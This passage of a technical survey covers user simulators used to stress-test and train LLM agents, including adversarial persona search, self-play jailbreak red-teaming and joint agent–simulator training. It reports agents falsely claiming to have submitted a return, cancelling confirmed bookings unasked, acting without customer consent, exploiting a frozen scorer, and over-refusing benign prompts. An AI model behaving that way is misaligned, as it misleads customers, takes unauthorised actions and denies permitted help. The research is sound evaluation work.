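In one MultiWOZ failure that the search produced, the winning instruction described a rushed, slightly annoyed customer who asks for one thing at a time and does not mention later tasks early. The customer booked a table for six at the Lucky Star restaurant for noon on Sunday, and the agent, gpt-5.4-nano, gave her a reference number. She then turned to the next part of her goal, a Monday train, and asked, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?"

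The customer had not mentioned a train. The agent took her question as a request to change the restaurant booking, cancelled the Sunday table and booked the same restaurant for Monday at 17:00. When it reported the new booking, she did not react and asked when the train from Cambridge to London would leave. The agent answered and booked the train, and she left without the table she wanted.

A human clerk might also have misunderstood the question, but would have asked before cancelling a confirmed booking, so the agent's failure is real. The simulated customer made it worse by ignoring a message that clearly gave the wrong day and time. Many real customers would have noticed, and the agent could then have tried to restore the booking. The validity test does not explicitly require the customer to correct the agent's mistakes, so the simulator can earn a reward by ignoring them.

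Two retail failures depend less on the customer's manner. In one, a customer wanted to return a kettle and a keyboard but keep a pet bed. The agent, kimi-k2.6, stated the refund and told her it had submitted the return, but it had only looked up the account and the order. She then asked about the return label four more times. A stricter judge might have rejected the conversation for repetition, but the agent made its false claim before she repeated the question.

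In the other, a customer asked the agent, gpt-5.4-nano, to exchange a broken office chair for the same model. The agent told her to choose a different one, and she picked a black leather chair. It confirmed that choice but recorded an exchange for the original model, which matched her first request but not what it had told her. The customer's message also contained the unrelated words "chef's knife ready". The generator does not receive the conversation, so it had little chance of detecting that the phrase was out of place.

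### Which strategies worked, and on which agents

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to extract the tactics from the winning instructions, grouped similar tactics and counted how many instructions used each. An instruction can use several tactics.

| Strategy | MultiWOZ | Tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a fact or a later goal only at a certain stage | 48% | 34% |
| Refers back to something said earlier instead of repeating it | 50% | 0% |
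| Asks for an option by rank or comparison, such as the latest one | 36% | 0% |
| Tests whether the agent separates an available option from a completed booking, or one reference number from another | 24% | 8% |
| Combines several items or orders | 0% | 18% |
| Changes or withholds agreement just before the agent acts | 6% | 14% |
| Requests actions in an order where one can block another | 0% | 8% |
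| Writes fragments or unclear messages | 10% | 0% |

Staged disclosure was the only strategy common in both benchmarks. The airline customer who mentions the moved meeting only when she confirms is an example, and ordinary people can easily do the same without meaning to cause trouble. The list is incomplete, because at least 18% of the tau-bench instructions fit none of the eight groups. It also describes the tactics that winning instructions contained, some of which may have played no part in causing the failures.

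To test whether the strategies would work on other agents, the researchers reused instructions found against one model on another. On retail tasks, instructions found against gpt-5.4-nano lowered the pass^4 of gemini-3.8-flash from 0.320 to 0.184, while instructions found against gemini-3.8-flash itself lowered it to 0.100. Neither set measurably lowered the pass^4 of gpt-5.6-sol, which was 0.296 with the standard customer, 0.264 with the instructions found against gpt-5.4-nano, and 0.304 with those found against gemini-3.8-flash. Searching directly against gpt-5.6-sol lowered its pass^4 to 0.112.

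Developers therefore have to repeat the search when they change the model behind the agent. Difficult conversations collected from an old model may make a new one look safe because its weaknesses are different. The transfer test is also some evidence that the tasks stayed possible. If the instructions had worked by making the customer impossible to help, they should have lowered gpt-5.6-sol's performance too.

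### One persona for many tasks

StressSim finds a separate instruction for each task and tests it on that task. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, instead look for one persona per agent and domain that also causes failures on tasks not used in the search. Their system, TIPER, searches for the persona that lowers the agent's score the most on average, while limiting how often the simulated customer changes the task or makes it impossible.

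The limit addresses simulator errors, which are common. The researchers checked 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier benchmark that varies the customer's traits, and found simulator errors serious enough to affect the task in 244 of them (28.0%).

TIPER divides the tasks into three sets. On the first, a language model studies the agent's failures and rewrites the persona to provoke more of them. If the new persona lowers the agent's score, TIPER tries it on the second set. It rejects the persona if too many of the failed conversations there did not follow the customer's instructions. TIPER keeps a persona unless another lowers the agent's score at least as much on every task and more on at least one, so personas that expose different weaknesses can remain. It then takes the persona that gave the agent the lowest average score on the second set and tests it on the third, which the search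 did not use.

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, average success fell in all 12 domains tested. The largest fall was in a mathematics test, from 89.9% to 56.2%. In the tau-bench family, success fell from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecom, 86.7% to 76.7% in airline, 78.4% to 71.6% in retail and 33.3% to 27.5% in banking. The researchers repeated the search for six other agents in four domains and found a drop every time, with a median of 22.9 percentage points across the seven agents. The size of the drop varied widely between agents, and GLM-5.2 lost only 0.8 points in mathematics.

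Xie and colleagues also compared TIPER with Shim and colleagues' fixed customers and with an adapted version of the search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026). The original search rewarded personas for resembling people, not for making the agent fail. In all eight comparisons, TIPER lowered the agent's score the most, by a median of 7.5 points more than the strongest alternative. At most 2.5% of its failed conversations contained a serious simulator error, compared with up to 21.4% for the alternatives. These results are better evidence for searching than the StressSim comparison, because the personas had to be effective on new tasks.

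A persona that must suit every task cannot exploit the details of one, so TIPER's attack on any single task is weaker. In retail, it reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all three attempts only from 57.4% to 55.6%, whereas StressSim reduced the pass^4 of two of its three agents to zero. These figures are not directly comparable because the agents and settings differ. TIPER's result is closer to an estimate of how an agent would cope with a certain kind of customer, while StressSim's is closer to the worst conversation that a difficult customer might have about each task.

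## Training the simulator and the agent against each other

With StressSim and TIPER, developers have to search for failures again whenever the agent changes. Joint training automates these repeated searches by continuing to train both the simulator and the agent.

### The two-player game

Let F be 1 if the agent fails in a valid conversation and 0 otherwise. Joint training aims for

min over agents of max over simulators of E[F],

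where E[F] is the average of F over conversations between the two. For any given agent, the inner part picks the simulator that makes it fail most often, which is what StressSim's search attempts. The outer part then picks the agent whose worst simulator does the least damage. This makes the game zero-sum.

Developers can't try every possible simulator, so they alternate between updating the agent and the simulator, freezing one while they update the other. The 2019 attacks on the negotiation agent used this method.

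Training the simulator and the agent in alternation can make them cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the airline agent can handle a cancellation in only two ways. A lenient agent cancels once the customer mentions insurance, and a strict one refuses if she mentions a work commitment. The simulator can play an ineligible customer whose meeting has moved, or an eligible one who is ill and will miss a meeting. The table gives the agent's failure rates.

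| | Ineligible customer | Eligible customer |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient agent | 60% | 0% |
| Strict agent | 0% | 30% |

When the agent is lenient, the simulator learns to play an ineligible customer. The agent then becomes strict, so the simulator switches to playing an eligible customer, and the agent becomes lenient again. Each update is an improvement against the other model's current behavior, but the agent eventually returns to its original behavior.

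The game has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. At this point, the agent is strict two-thirds of the time, and the simulator plays the eligible customer two-thirds of the time. The agent then fails in 20% of conversations, whichever customer it meets. To do better, it has to learn a third strategy, which is to ask for the reason and compare it with the insurance terms. Small updates and training against old opponents make circling less likely, but they don't ensure that the agent learns this strategy.

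### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a much stronger result for a simpler game. In their system, Self-RedTeam, an attacker writes one prompt, a defender answers it once, and a judge model scores the answer. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it. They show that at an equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

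The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sends this prompt would bring the average score down to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender would never score below 0 if it refused every prompt, so it could gain by switching to that strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

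This argument assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, that a refusal never scores below 0, and that the two sides have reached an equilibrium. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training will converge.

Their training reward is also more complicated than the one in the theorem, because a defender that refuses everything would be useless. Half of the starting prompts are benign, and the attacker also gains when the defender refuses one of these. Let h be the reward for a harmless response and f the reward for correctly choosing whether to refuse. The main outcomes are:

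| Prompt | Defender's response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | h + f |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −h − f |
| Benign | Gives a harmless answer | h + f |
| Benign | Refuses | h − f |
| Benign | Gives a harmful answer | f − h |

The proof holds if h is larger than f but fails if they are equal, because a needless refusal and a harmful answer to a benign prompt then both score 0. The training also rewards both sides for writing in the right format and the attacker for keeping the intent of its starting prompt, and these rewards are not zero-sum.

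Liu and colleagues treat the additional requirements as limits on which attackers and defenders are allowed, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. However, one of these limits forbids refusing benign prompts, which excludes the always-refusing defender used in the proof. The proof would need a different defender, one that refuses or safely answers every harmful prompt and safely answers every benign one. The training is meant to produce such a defender, so the proof can't assume that the model can become one.

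The guarantee applies even less well to customer service, where no reply is always safe. Refusing or transferring the customer to a human is itself a failure when the customer is entitled to help. An equilibrium may then resemble the airline example, where the agent fails a fifth of the time.

### Rewarding the simulator for resistance

*Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also applies strictly zero-sum training to longer conversations. Its system, GAIA, trains a persuader and a resister, such as a buyer and a seller. The resister's reward is the negative of the persuader's. On each side, a trainable planner picks a strategy from a fixed list, and a frozen language model turns it into a message. Before the persuader's planner chooses, a language model infers the resister's emotion, goal and likely next action.

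GAIA starts with several resisters of differing skill, saved at different stages of imitation training. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, adding more varied resisters never lowers the persuader's guaranteed improvement.

Exact equilibria are hard to reach, so GAIA aims for an approximate one, in which neither side could gain more than a small amount ε by behaving differently. If the persuader averages 0.70 and ε is 0.05, no other persuader could average more than 0.75 against this resister, and no other resister could push this persuader below 0.65. Wang and colleagues report that GAIA outperformed earlier methods on three datasets. But the resister isn't rewarded for behaving reasonably, and a seller who rejects every offer scores well. Only the list of strategies and the fixed language model keep the resister's behavior plausible.

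Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, include reasonableness in the reward. In their system, MASP, the agent tries to change the user's mind or mood, for example by persuading her to donate to charity. MASP represents the user's hidden mental state with text for her belief, desire and intention, and numbers for her receptivity, her confidence and how positive she feels.

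A model called the teacher estimates this state from the conversation, the goal and any profile of the user. GPT-4o labelled human conversations with mental states, and the teacher learned from these labels. The researchers then froze the teacher and used it to compute the rewards. A second model, the student, sees only the conversation and learns to copy the teacher's estimates. The simulator receives the state as text, but the agent receives only the student's estimate.

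MASP measures progress relative to where each user started. Let z₀ be her initial state, z_t her current state and z* the target. Then

s_t = (z_t − z₀)·(z* − z₀) / (z* − z₀)·(z* − z₀),

where the dot is a weighted product. Progress is 0 at the start and 1 at the target. (The researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

For the charity task, the target values for receptivity, confidence and positive feeling are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Leaving aside the three texts, suppose the user starts at 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and a good explanation moves her to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Her progress is then 0.49/1.25, or about 0.39. If the agent next pesters her for money and her receptivity falls to 0.4, her progress drops to about 0.26.

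With the weights from the charity task, the rewards for each turn are:

agent: Δs − 0.25 × (student's squared error)

simulator: −Δs + 0.5q

Here Δs is the change in progress, and q is 1 if a judge model finds the user's reply rational given her mental state, −1 if it finds the reply irrational, and 0 if the judge's output is unreadable. After the pestering, Δs is about −0.13, so the simulator earns 0.63 for a rational reply and −0.37 for an irrational one. The agent loses 0.13 plus the penalty for the student's error. It can reduce that penalty only by making the user easier to read, for instance by asking her a question.

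A rational reply scores 1 point more than an irrational one, the same amount as for moving the user all the way from her starting state to the target. The simulator therefore rarely gains by refusing unreasonably unless the judge misses it. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 91.8% of 425 turns. But every rational reply adds another 0.5 points, so if an agreement ends the conversation, the simulator also has a reason to delay agreeing.

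Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the teacher, freeze it, and train the student to copy it.
2. Train the agent and the simulator to imitate the two sides of human conversations, and keep copies as references.
3. Freeze the simulator, run conversations and update the agent.
4. Freeze the agent, run conversations and update the simulator.
5. Update the student on a mixture of new and human conversations, then return to step 3.

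A penalty keeps the simulator and the agent close to their reference copies. The teacher that scores the agent is frozen, so the agent's training cannot corrupt it. But the agent can still learn wording that the teacher wrongly scores as progress, just as UserLM-2.0 learned to satisfy a fixed detector.

The researchers used the rationality reward only for the charity task. For emotional support, empathy and price negotiation, they set its weight to zero, so only the penalty for departing from the reference copy restrained the simulator. The results on those three tasks therefore do not test rational resistance as a reward.

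### How much self-play contributed

The charity test used 99 conversations of up to eight exchanges, with agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small model. At test time, MASP also used a scaffold with a warm-up routine for the start of the conversation and a routine that prompts the agent to ask for the donation. The planner-only baseline used the scaffold without self-play. The table gives success rates with the "hard" user, which was the adversarially trained simulator.

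| Training | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human conversations | 0.576 | 0.616 (planner-only) |
| Imitation, then self-play | 0.626 | 0.788 (full MASP) |

With the scaffold, self-play added 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 29 points. Without it, self-play added 5 points (62 successes instead of 57), which could easily be due to chance. The imitation agent without a scaffold also sampled at a much higher temperature than the full system (0.75 instead of 0.3), which may explain some of the gap. With the "soft" user, which only imitates people, self-play without the scaffold produced 60 successes and imitation produced 61.

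Liu and colleagues also count the successes in which the user's replies were consistently rational until she agreed. With the hard user, full MASP had such successes in 56.6% of conversations, compared with 38.4% for the planner-only baseline. But without the scaffold, the self-play agent did worse than the imitation agent, 39.4% against 45.5%. So self-play seems to have made the agent better at using the scaffold, but there is little evidence that it made the agent more persuasive without it. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so even the larger gain might change in another run.

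The hard user also gives MASP an advantage, because the agent trained against versions of that simulator and the baselines did not. The price negotiation test is fairer, because the agent plays the buyer and the hard opponent is a seller that only imitates people. MASP closed an acceptable deal in 62.1% of 838 test cases, compared with 55.8% for the imitation agent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

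After adversarial training, the seller more often accepted deals that favoured the buyer, which left the imitation seller as the harder opponent. Liu and colleagues do not explain this, but the seller was rewarded according to the teacher's estimate of its mental state, not the price. It could therefore score well while still giving in. Developers should check that a simulator trained to be difficult has become more difficult.

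On the emotional support task, MASP succeeded with every hard user, but the planner-only baseline already succeeded with 98.0% of them, so self-play could raise the success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

### Adapting only the choice of customer

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEAD* that training the simulated user is unfair. Their agent phones restaurant owners and tries to sign them up for a promotion. A simulated owner can win by saying no, without having to find good moves as a chess player does. If the owner can reject a good pitch or accept a bad one, the agent can no longer learn from the reward which pitch was better.

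When the simulated owner was trained together with the agent, the owner began to agree or hang up regardless of what the agent said. GPT-5.1 rated this owner's likeness to a human at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for an owner that stayed fixed. The agent completed 35.2% of calls, fewer than the 38.7% that the base model, Qwen2.5-14B, completed without any training.

SEAD therefore freezes the owner and adapts only the starting profile. A profile combines five levels of cooperation, four of emotion and six of trust, which gives 120 combinations. It also includes behaviours drawn from more than 100,000 real conversations, such as asking whether the caller is an AI. After each round, SEAD calculates the completion rate (CR) for each combination and selects profiles with a probability proportional to

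1 − |CR − 0.5|.

If only three profiles existed, with completion rates of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the rule would give the following result.

| Completion rate | Weight | Share of new calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 23.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 47.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 28.6% |

The rule gives the most weight to profiles with a rate of 0.5 because the agent learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, and a profile where it always fails provides no successes to compare. The preference is mild, though, since such a profile still gets half the weight of one with a rate of 0.5.

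SEAD works more like a teacher choosing exercises of the right difficulty than like an adversary, though Dai and colleagues call it adversarial learning. A simulator rewarded for failures would always choose the profile with a completion rate of 0, but SEAD gives that profile the same weight as one with a completion rate of 1, where the agent never fails.

Aiming for a completion rate of half, rather than for failure, rules out impossible tasks, because the agent sometimes succeeds. But the rule is a poor way to find consistent errors. If the airline agent always cancels the ticket when the customer gives her reason late, her profile has a completion rate of 0, and SEAD would choose her half as often as a customer with whom the agent is only unreliable.

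The complete system reached a completion rate of 52.0%, 13.3 points above the base model. Most of this gain did not depend on adaptation. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the frozen owner reached 47.7%, structured profiles raised this to 50.2%, and the adaptive rule added the last 1.8 points. When the simulated owner was trained too, with no other change to the 47.7% version, the rate was 35.2%. This is the most direct evidence against rewarding a simulator without constraining it, although the researchers did not test a trained owner with a check on its behaviour, such as MASP's rationality judge.

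### Letting a coding agent adjust the training

EAU, by Cai and colleagues, uses a separate coding agent, usually Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, to adapt the simulator. The coding agent reads the training logs and conversations at regular intervals. It can rewrite the rules of a scripted user, change how much the user reveals in one reply, add rewards for partial progress, adjust the learning settings or restart the run.

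The game is not zero-sum, because the coding agent gains nothing when the trained agent fails. The coding agent may make the task harder only when the trained agent's recent success rate has reached 80%. The software rejected four changes under this rule on ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent writes a program with help from a simulated colleague.

A supervisor that can read code can also repair the environment, as it did with the faulty question counter, which neither player in a two-sided game could do. But some of its changes created new problems. When it let the simulated colleague reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the colleague gave away the reference solution. When it made the colleague volunteer information more often, the success rate rose, but the share of turns in which the agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The coding agent noticed both effects and reversed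 the changes, whereas an automatic rule based only on the success rate would have kept the second one.

On ColBench, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 60.0% of tasks after training with EAU, compared with 43.9% with the best earlier method and 20.0% with EAU's underlying learning algorithm alone. A coding agent given only a general instruction to improve the training reached 20.7%. On τ²-bench the gain was smaller, with average success rising from 18.5% with the learning algorithm alone to 21.5% with EAU. EAU led in the airline and telecom domains, but in retail it reached 18.1%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

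These comparisons do not hold computation constant. EAU could use up to five training runs for each experiment, as well as a frontier model to supervise them. Some of the improvement also came from repairing faults, so the overall improvement does not show how much an agent gains from a simulator that changes with it. In the two ColBench runs analysed, the balance between scripted and model-written users stayed at half and half throughout, although it is one of the main settings that EAU can change.

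### Moving opponents compared with fixed ones

Self-RedTeam provides the closest controlled comparison, although its game lasts only one exchange. One model plays both attacker and defender, reasoning privately before each move. The attacker rewrites a harmful prompt to look more innocent or a benign prompt to look more suspicious, and it earns a reward for keeping the original intent. The researchers compared this with training the same model as a defender on a fixed set of prompts. They added ordinary instruction data in both cases because the quality of the model's general answers fell sharply without it.

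The table gives the results of fixed → moving training. The first two columns show how often attacks succeeded on two benchmarks of disguised harmful prompts, and the last shows how often the model answered benign prompts that looked harmful.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% → 53.9% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 98.5% → 96.6% |
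| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% → 48.9% | 15.9% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% → 37.2% | 8.4% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% → 21.4% | 13.7% → 14.4% | 94.1% → 93.6% |

The moving attacker helped all four models on WildJailbreak, but on HarmBench it helped two and slightly hurt the other two. All four refused benign prompts slightly more often. The attacker's starting prompts came from the plain part of WildJailbreak, so the clearest gains were on prompts that closely resembled the training material.

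Even these gains may not come from the attacker's continued adaptation. The defender in the fixed condition practised only on plain prompts, whereas self-play also supplied disguised ones. Self-play used 50% more training examples too, and without the instruction data it took 44% to 48% longer. A better control would train the defender on an equally large, fixed collection of disguised prompts. That would show whether the attacker needs to keep adapting or only needs to disguise its prompts once.

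The researchers also tested the trained models with attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Training lowered the success rate of these attacks from 76% to 66% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 88% to 80% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on single prompts therefore gave only limited protection in conversations.

The evidence on the attacker's side is stronger. When the defender stayed fixed, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts. When the defender also learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on meaning. A fixed defender never repairs its weakness, so the attacker can keep succeeding with the same tactic. A simulator trained against a fixed agent could likewise find the same failure hundreds of times. StressSim reduces this risk by searching separately for each task.

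More varied attacks are not necessarily more realistic. The self-play attacks were much less likely under the original model, with a perplexity of 24.7 compared with 8.6 for attacks developed against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign of novelty, but in a user simulator it could also mean that customers don't write that way.

Including benign prompts did not fully prevent over-refusal. Before self-play, Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4% of the benign prompts that looked harmful. It answered 52.8% after self-play without private reasoning, 85.2% with private reasoning, and 93.6% with both private reasoning and the instruction data. A service agent would need practice with legitimate customers whose requests look suspicious, such as the traveller who is ill and also has a meeting, and developers would have to check how many of them it turns away.

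Using one model for both roles saves memory, but the two roles may require different skills. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had language models try to talk each other out of money, and found that skill at persuading and skill at resisting were only weakly correlated (0.33). A model that plays a difficult customer convincingly may therefore be a mediocre agent, so developers should measure each role separately.

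### Fixing failures and keeping them as tests

Developers can also run the joint training cycle by hand, searching for failures in the current agent, fixing the causes and searching again. A person then checks each failure before it changes the agent, and can discard failures caused by impossible customers or verifier mistakes, which joint training would reward. Developers can also fix some failures without training, for example by clarifying the domain rules or adding a tool that blocks a forbidden call.

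Each confirmed failure can then become a regression test, which developers run after every change to check that the old fault has not returned. These tests would expose the circling in the earlier airline example, because the saved test with the ineligible customer would fail if the agent became lenient again.

For such a test, developers need to save the simulated customer's instructions, the starting database and the success check, and then run the conversation again. A saved transcript is not enough, because the customer's old replies may make no sense once the agent answers differently. Developers also have to run the conversation several times. If the agent failed in 30% of attempts before the fix and the fix did nothing, it would still pass nine attempts in a row about 4% of the time. If the fix reduced the failure rate to 5%, the agent would pass all nine only 63% of the time, so one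 failure does not prove the fix was useless. Comparing failure rates before and after the fix is better than requiring the agent to pass every attempt.

The main weakness of regression tests is that they cover only known failures. StressSim's transfer tests showed that instructions that cause failures in one model may not cause them in another, even if that model has serious faults of its own, so a model that passes the saved tests still needs a new search. Training on the saved failures also carries a risk, since it made Zhu and colleagues' mental health chatbot fail more often with simulated users.

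Joint training makes more sense when failures are too numerous to fix individually and a reliable verifier can score thousands of conversations without supervision. Safety testing with single prompts comes closer to meeting these conditions than customer service does. In MASP, SEAD, GAIA and Self-RedTeam, the agent only talks and has no customer records to change. EAU trained agents that call tools under domain rules, but its simulator received no reward for their failures. For an airline, searching for failures, fixing them and retesting is the better place to start. Joint training is worthwhile only if it beats that procedure with the same amount of computation, and none of these experiments made that comparison.

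## Why the trained agent can be brittle

An agent is brittle if it does well with the simulator it trained with and badly with other users. A lower success rate with other users does not prove this, because they may simply be harder to serve. Write S(A→B) for the success rate of an agent trained with simulator A and tested with simulator B. Then there are two gaps:

test gap = S(A→A) − S(A→B)

training gap = S(B→B) − S(A→B)

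The test gap reflects both the agent's brittleness and the difficulty of user simulator B. The training gap compares an agent trained with A to one trained with B, both tested with the same user, so it measures how much performance the agent lost by training with A instead of B.

Training against a frozen simulator can make an agent brittle because the agent overfits to that simulator's behaviour. A simulator that keeps learning avoids some of this, but it can end up using only a few attacks, the two sides can cycle between strategies, and the agent can forget old defences while it learns new ones.

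### Simulator collapse

The blog post *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* points out that if some wording coerces the simulator into cooperating, the agent will find it with enough training, even if people would not react the same way.

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this problem simulator collapse. It starts with mode collapse, a language model's tendency to give its most typical answer nearly every time, even when many answers are plausible. An agent trained with a simulator that does this learns a narrow strategy that exploits the typical answer, and the strategy works poorly with other simulators and people.

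Suppose the airline agent needs the customer's reason for cancelling. It can ask "Anything else I should know?" or ask for the reason directly. Suppose the vague question gets the reason from the simulator 98% of the time but from real customers only 60% of the time, while the direct question gets it 95% of the time from both. Training against the simulator will teach the agent to ask the vague question, which works 3 percentage points better with the simulator but 35 points worse with customers.

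Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. One changes only how the simulator chooses its reply. The model lists several possible replies with a probability for each, and one is drawn at random using those probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), which introduced this method, traces mode collapse partly to the preference data used to train assistants, which favours typical text. In the example, the simulator might give "No, that's all" a probability of 30%, and the vague question would then do worse than the direct one. But these probabilities are the model's guesses and may not match how often customers give each reply.

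The other remedy, co-training, trains the agent with a population of simulators that also learn, so the agent can't rely on one simulator's habits. Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on τ²-bench, on CooperBench and on Persuasion for Good, where the agent asks for a donation to charity. Verbalized sampling raised success with held-out simulators by up to 9% compared with training against a single simulator, and co-training raised it by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar gain. Both remedies also kept the agent's behaviour varied, whereas training with one simulator made it uniform.

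These are the largest gains, not the averages. Verbalized sampling produced a good part of the improvement with a simulator that never learned, which suggests that variety matters at least as much as adaptation. This would fit the result in SEAD, where training a single simulated restaurant owner alongside the agent made the agent worse.

### Agents tested with unfamiliar users

The best evidence that the choice of simulator affects real users comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another, the learned simulator, was the same model further trained on users' messages from about 270,000 real chatbot conversations. The table gives average scores from judge models, out of 100.

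| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator, used only in tests | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the prompted simulator has a training gap of 9.6 points when it is tested with the learned one. There is no gap in the other direction, since the two assistants did equally well with the prompted simulator. When Suh and colleagues compared two assistants turn by turn with the learned simulator, both did worse in later turns, but the one trained with a prompted simulator declined faster.

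Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on a writing task, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the learned simulator 58.1% of the time. The tests with unfamiliar simulators had therefore ranked the assistants correctly but overstated the improvement in the one trained with the prompted simulator, which gained 12 points with the learned simulator and nothing measurable with people. The judge models that scored the simulated conversations had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to write replies that those models score highly.

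On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Better prompting, which added personas and started from real opening messages, raised this to 61.3%, while the learned simulator raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model for the prompted simulator made no significant difference, but a larger learned simulator raised the rate to 75.0%. A more capable model apparently simulates customers better only if it has data on their behavior.

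*MIMESIS* reports a similar advantage for agents. The researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own simulator, then tested both with nine simulators that neither had trained with. Across eight environments, the first agent averaged 26.10 and the second 29.54. The second scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. The set-up follows *UserRL* (2025), which is more favourable to ordinary simulators and treats those built on open models as a training option whose benefits carry over.

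Adding coaching raised the average to 31.09. The MIMESIS simulator writes a private thought before each message, and a coaching model uses the thought and the message to suggest how the agent's previous reply could have been better. A copy of the agent with this advice in its input then rates each word of the original reply, and training strengthens the words the copy rates as more likely. The agent doesn't receive the advice when it talks to users.

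All nine test users were simulators, which can be a poor guide to how an agent will do with real people. In the same study, a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tau-bench conversations with real users but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading models played the customer.

### Harder customers are not always better training

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers should train agents with more difficult customers. They replaced random sentences in the simulated customer's replies with an "inaudible" marker. The simulator's information and goals stayed the same, and it was not told which sentences the agent had missed. The table gives success rates in the retail domain of τ²-bench for agents built on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

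| Agent trained with | Tested with full replies | 20% masked | 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The agent trained with full replies has a test gap of 12.7 points when 40% of the sentences are missing. But its training gap is −2.0, because the agent trained under those conditions did slightly worse. By this measure, the first agent is not brittle, since masked customers are harder for agents trained either way. Mixing masking rates or raising the rate gradually did not help beyond the noise between runs.

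On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, instructing the agent to ask for missing details made it ask five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate barely changed. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to identify which requirement of the task is still open.

The proposed remedy, STAGPO, changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then compares turns from different rollouts that reached the same situation, so a useful question can earn its own credit instead of sharing one score with the whole conversation. On ToolWOZ with 40% masking, a smaller model reached 76.8% with STAGPO, compared with 62.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point. A difficult simulator may therefore be of little use until the training method can identify which of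 the agent's replies affected the outcome.

Training with full replies created one weakness that did not show up in the success rate. When the masking removed the customer's "yes", the trained agent went ahead 78% of the time, while the untrained agent went ahead 18% of the time and asked again 74% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so the agent gained nothing by waiting for consent. In the airline example, it might cancel a ticket without having heard the customer agree.

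Masking sentences left a visible marker, but a customer who omits a fact gives no sign that anything is missing. The negative result may not apply to other kinds of difficulty, such as vague or mistaken customers.

### When the agent outgrows its simulator

Even a simulator trained on real conversations is reliable only in situations like those in its data. Suh and colleagues explain that an improving agent behaves differently from the chatbots in the recordings, so it leads conversations into situations the simulator has no examples of. The simulator's replies then become less realistic, and the agent can learn to exploit them. Suppose the airline agent starts quoting the insurance terms in its first message. If no recorded customer received such a message, the simulator may accept the terms without objection, and the agent will learn that quoting them always works.

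*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) proves that one type of simulator becomes unreliable when it talks to an agent that differs from those in its training data, and that its errors multiply from turn to turn. The researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine shopping agents and tested them with four others.

Suh and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers can start each rollout partway through a real conversation and simulate only a few turns, so fewer errors build up. But the agent may then never learn habits whose benefits come later. For example, if asking for the reason prevents a wrong cancellation six messages later, a two-message rollout ends before the agent can be rewarded for asking. Developers can also use a simulator that estimates its own uncertainty, or regularly collect new conversations between people and the current agent and retrain the simulator on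 them. The last option addresses the cause, but it brings back the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

Adversarial self-play also keeps updating the simulator, but without new data from people, so it does not solve this problem.

### Narrowing, cycling and forgetting

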